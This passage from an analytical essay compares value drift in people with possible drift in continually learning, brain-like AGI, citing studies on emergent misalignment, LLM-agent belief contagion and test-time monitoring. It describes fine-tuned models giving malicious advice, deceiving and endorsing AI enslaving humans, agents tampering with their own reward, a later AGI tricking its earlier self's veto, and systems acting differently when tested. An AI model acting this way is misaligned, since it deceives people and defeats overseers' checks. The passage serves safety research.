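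Evidence from individual adults is more reassuring. Adults learn something every day, yet the fastest average drift in the Dutch values panel was about 0.02 standard deviations a year. Continual learning is therefore compatible with values that stay much the same for decades.

Innate drives may be one reason. Suppose the pull of choir night has settled at 1 and a quarrel cuts it to 0.5. Under the simple rule for that pull, if the man keeps going and the evenings are as pleasant as before, the same reward brings it back up to 0.76 after seven evenings. If he stays away, it remains at 0.5. A fixed reward function would correct a machine's learned values in a similar way, but only for as long as the machine kept doing the things its designers meant to reward.

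The machine's drives might also differ from ours. Byrnes considers careful design of the Steering Subsystem, which supplies innate drives, one of the most powerful ways to influence what an AGI will want. Programmers could make an AGI's reward code more constant than a human hypothalamus, which ages and responds to hormones. But they could also leave out the social instincts that seem to keep human values centered on other people, through carelessness or because nobody yet knows how to write them. The steadiness of human values is weak evidence about a machine without those instincts.

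### What sudden changes in people can show

The human cases are stronger evidence that value change is hard to foresee than that it is sudden. Hui and colleagues couldn't pick out future converts, but most converts describe a change that took months or years. The few conversions that may have been sudden, such as Ratisbonne's, happened to people whom nobody had assessed beforehand.

Many of the rapid changes with the clearest dates came from damage or disease, and they reveal little about learning. E.V.R.'s surgery and the schoolteacher's tumor suggest that values, or at least the ability to act on them, depend on particular parts of the brain. The closest equivalent in a machine would be a hardware fault, or an edit by an engineer or an intruder. These are real dangers, but engineers can use an ordinary remedy: compare the system with a clean copy and restore it.

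The patients who began gambling while taking Parkinson's drugs are more relevant. The usual explanation is that their learning still worked, but the drug falsified the signal they were learning from. A programming error that made a machine learn less from failures than from successes could have the same effect, and the machine would acquire new desires by a process that looked normal. Correcting the error might not remove those desires, just as stopping the drug often failed to end the patients' compulsions.

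### Rare changes in a fast machine

Abrupt value change is rare in people, but a machine could have far more experience than any person. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed and to number in the millions before long. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has an abrupt change of values in a given year, and a machine's risk per year of experience is the same. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed would accumulate 10,000 years of experience in one calendar year, so about ten of them would have such a change.

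Slow drift could also become fast in calendar time. At 100 times human speed, a drift of 0.02 standard deviations per year of experience would amount to 2 standard deviations per calendar year, if it continued in one direction. Overseers could find the machine very different at the next annual review, even if it changed no faster per year of experience than a Dutch adult.

Both calculations assume that an hour of a machine's experience is as likely to change its values as an hour of a person's. Much of what changes people, such as loneliness, bereavement or a new circle of friends, might not affect a machine at all. On the other hand, an attacker with a copy of the machine could try a thousand arguments on it and keep the one that works, which no missionary or recruiter can do with a person. The copies would also start out identical, so an argument that changed one might change them all.

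### Saving, inspecting and rerunning

Engineers can save a machine's complete state, which nobody can do with a person. If a machine's values changed in March, they could restore the version from February and repeat the same experiences without one book to see whether the change still happened. Psychologists can't rerun a convert's life to see whether she would have joined the church without the hymn that made her cry. A saved copy also stays the same, whereas a convert's memories can change as she retells her story.

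Byrnes considers starting up an earlier version of an AGI from time to time and letting it veto some of the later version's decisions. The AGI's younger self could then defend its own ideals, whereas the young Russian had to rely on his wife to defend his. Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea but not a complete solution. The later version might trick the earlier one, or it might have changed for the better, in which case the earlier version would hold it back.

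Inspecting such a system would be harder than saving a copy of it. Byrnes compares inspection to receiving a list of all the connections in chess champion Magnus Carlsen's brain and trying to judge from it how his game is going. An AGI would also form concepts that no human has, and might think too fast for anyone to check each thought. One alternative is to train predictors, like the Thought Assessors in his model, to estimate things people understand, such as whether a plan is honest. But these predictors would depend on the machine's own concepts, so if its concept of honesty shifted, a reassuring score might no longer mean what it used to.

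### Loosemore's case for stability

AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2011) argues in *Safety of human-like motivation systems* that a machine with a humanlike motivation system could be extremely stable. He describes the mind as many simple elements, each adjusting to its neighbors until they fit together. He thinks motivation works the same way, through a very large number of weak constraints that support one another. On this view, a machine that started out with empathy for humans couldn't adopt a bizarre new motive, because the motive would violate too many constraints at once and the machine would always settle back toward the same large attractor.

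He argues that random damage wouldn't make such a machine violent either. A cosmic ray that hit its motivation system would be about as likely to give it a new set of violent aims as to give a person a working third arm.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore contrasts this design with a logical AI that pursues explicitly written goals. The title refers to a machine told to maximize human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thinks this scenario assumes a machine that trusts its reasoning absolutely, although it must know that its reasoning can fail. He also points out that nobody has built a logical AI with general intelligence, whereas about seven billion people have minds of the swarm type.

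Loosemore's account fits the slow drift of adult values and the churchgoer's network, in which beliefs restore one another after a small disturbance. But this mutual support can also make a change sudden. With four fully connected beliefs, the churchgoer gives up the first when the pressure on each exceeds 3. With 20, the pressure has to exceed 19, but once the first belief goes, the other 19 follow. Having many constraints therefore makes a collapse less likely under a given pressure, but more complete if it happens. The churchgoer's network also has two attractors, and Loosemore gives no reason to think that a machine's motivation would have only one.

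Evidence from brain injuries supports part of what he says about damage, since injuries seldom give people an elaborate new set of aims. But an injury can lead someone to do harm without giving them new aims. The schoolteacher's tumor, for example, may only have weakened his control over an urge he already had.

Loosemore concedes that humans aren't safe, but he blames the selfish and aggressive parts of human motivation, which evolution supplied and he thinks an engineer could leave out. Minai would doubt that this is possible, since he thinks any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation, from which other drives such as dominance-seeking develop. Empathy alone may not make an agent safe either, if unusual sympathy led Clayton Waagner to make his anthrax threats.

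### Why fixing one kind of drift can worsen another

Herd and colleagues argue that writing a machine's goal permanently into its code prevents motivation drift, in which an agent comes to want something different, but leaves the machine badly exposed to representation drift, in which its concepts change. They discuss an agent built to make as many diamonds as possible, whose programmers define a diamond by how carbon atoms attach to one another. When the agent later learns about quarks and deeper levels of physics, it's no longer obvious what the old definition refers to in its new picture of the world. Human happiness is much harder to define than a diamond. A machine with the fixed goal of making people happy might behave kindly at first, then conclude that forcibly giving them heroin would work better.

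In brain-like motivation, value spreads by association, so an aim such as helping the poor can survive the loss of the belief that first justified it. But the same process lets an agent pick up aims that nobody intended. Herd and colleagues also consider an agent that deliberately tampers with itself, either by changing what it finds rewarding or by changing its picture of the world so that its goals only seem to be met.

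| Kind of change | Example | With a fixed goal | With brain-like motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | A person learns to like mushrooms | Eliminated | A risk |
| Representation drift | The diamond maker learns about quarks | Possibly catastrophic | Much milder |
| Tampering with motivation | An agent gives itself the equivalent of a perfect drug | Less likely | A risk |
| Tampering with representations | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of caring for real ones | Less likely, if the goal rules out simulations | Hard to avoid |

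A fixed reward function doesn't put a brain-like AGI in the third column, because the machine would still learn its goals from experience.

Herd and colleagues reason from how such systems might work, without an experiment, and say their analysis doesn't allow a firm conclusion. The human evidence for the advantage they see in brain-like motivation is also weak, since neither the Belgian nor the American study of former believers found strong evidence that benevolence outlasts faith. If human values outlast their original justification less often than Herd and colleagues suppose, a brain-like design would be more exposed to both kinds of drift.

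### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

No brain-like AGI exists to test, but researchers have changed the behavior of language models in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the retrained model also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans.

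The results later appeared in Nature as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave misaligned answers to none of them.

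The effect disappeared when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. So the model was probably responding to what the examples implied about the writer's intentions. Knowing why they are doing something may protect people in a similar way. The prisoners Lifton studied knew they were confessing under pressure, which may help explain why so few became lasting converts.

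It's unclear whether the change in a model is sudden. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no jump in the model's internal representations that reliably predicted when misbehavior began. The representations moved back and forth throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse. A few good examples seemed to cure the misbehavior almost at once, but this depended on a superficial feature of the training data. When the researchers removed that feature without changing the meaning, they could make the model misbehave and recover repeatedly. They suspect that some of the reported effect comes from such superficial features.

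Some of the result may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before the narrow training, and used it to predict detailed alignment scores on those questions after the training. They also varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that behaved better overall while fitting the training data as well. Psychologists have no comparable way to predict such changes in people. But Zhang and colleagues knew which training the model was about to receive, whereas the makers of an AGI out in the world wouldn't know what it would read.

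These experiments show that learning in one area can change behavior in others, which supports the second premise. They don't show how a brain-like AGI would change. An engineer chose the training data and ran the training as a separate step, which is very different from learning on the job. A language model also begins by imitating a vast amount of human text, so the narrow training may have brought out a kind of character it could already imitate rather than given it new values.

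### Hysteresis in groups of language models

Hysteresis, in which a change outlasts the pressure that caused it, is easier to test in software than in people. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told language-model agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked whether they accepted it too. When the temperature was plausible, agents were more likely than not to accept the claim once 3 expert peers or about 9 unreliable ones had. Agents that expected a heat wave or a cold snap needed more persuading to accept a mild 22°C.

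The researchers then connected 30 agents in a network. Near a critical level of plausibility, the same claim sometimes spread to most of the group and sometimes died out under identical conditions. When the researchers gradually added permanent believers, the other agents eventually came to believe the claim too, and this consensus remained after the permanent believers were removed. The difference between the effects of adding and removing believers was largest for the least plausible claims.

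The churchgoer's network would produce this pattern, but here part of it was written into the agents' instructions. The standard prompt described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do, and agents with a skeptical prompt never gave in. The hysteresis was also a property of the group, not of any single agent. Both models were small, their weights never changed, and the claims were about weather and commuting times. Banerjee and Moghaddas caution that their results may not apply to moral beliefs.

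If copies of a brain-like AGI talked to one another and behaved like these agents, resetting one copy after a bad idea had spread might achieve little, because the others would persuade it again.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers usually test an AI system before release and assume the results will hold for every user afterward. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, warns that many alignment methods also assume a single unchanging model. Pacchiardi and colleagues give examples of how this assumption could fail without anyone intending harm. A medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might get worse at protecting patients' privacy. In one real case, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" conversational style also made it mention goblins more often.

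One proposal is to test how a system changes with experience as well as how it starts out. Many copies would go through long simulated careers with different users, some of them hostile. At intervals, testers would pause each copy's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies. They would use these records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. This would be the kind of prospective study that research on conversion mostly lacks, and testers could repeat it as often as their resources allow.

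Even a large trial could miss rare failures. If 1,000 simulated careers all ended well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 failures among a million deployed copies. This estimate assumes that real life resembles the simulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a system might behave differently if it recognized the test.

They identify two deeper obstacles, both familiar from the models of human belief. The system may be so sensitive that tiny differences in experience lead to very different outcomes. It may also have several attractors, so that a thousand careers settle into good behavior but a rare sequence of events leads to bad behavior. Tests can prove that such an outcome exists by producing one bad career, but they can't rule it out, however many careers go well. Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it can give much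 confidence, because he has seen a great deal of human behavior and still has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

Developers could instead design systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive learning rules, under which two slightly different copies of a system become more alike when they have the same experiences. The rule for the pull of choir night works this way. With a learning rate of 0.1, each shared evening shrinks the difference between two people's pulls by a tenth. But the influence of the past fades just as quickly, and after 50 evenings only about half a percent of the original pull remains. A machine that learned its values this way would be predictable, but its early training would not keep it good unless later experience continued to teach it good values.

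Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest a circuit breaker that pauses learning, or restores an earlier version, when the monitor can no longer forecast what the system will become. This would work best against gradual change. If a single conversation could transform the machine, the monitor would have to trigger the breaker before the conversation ended. With each pause, the developer would also lose some of what the machine would have learned, and the researchers note that nothing currently obliges developers to build in such controls.
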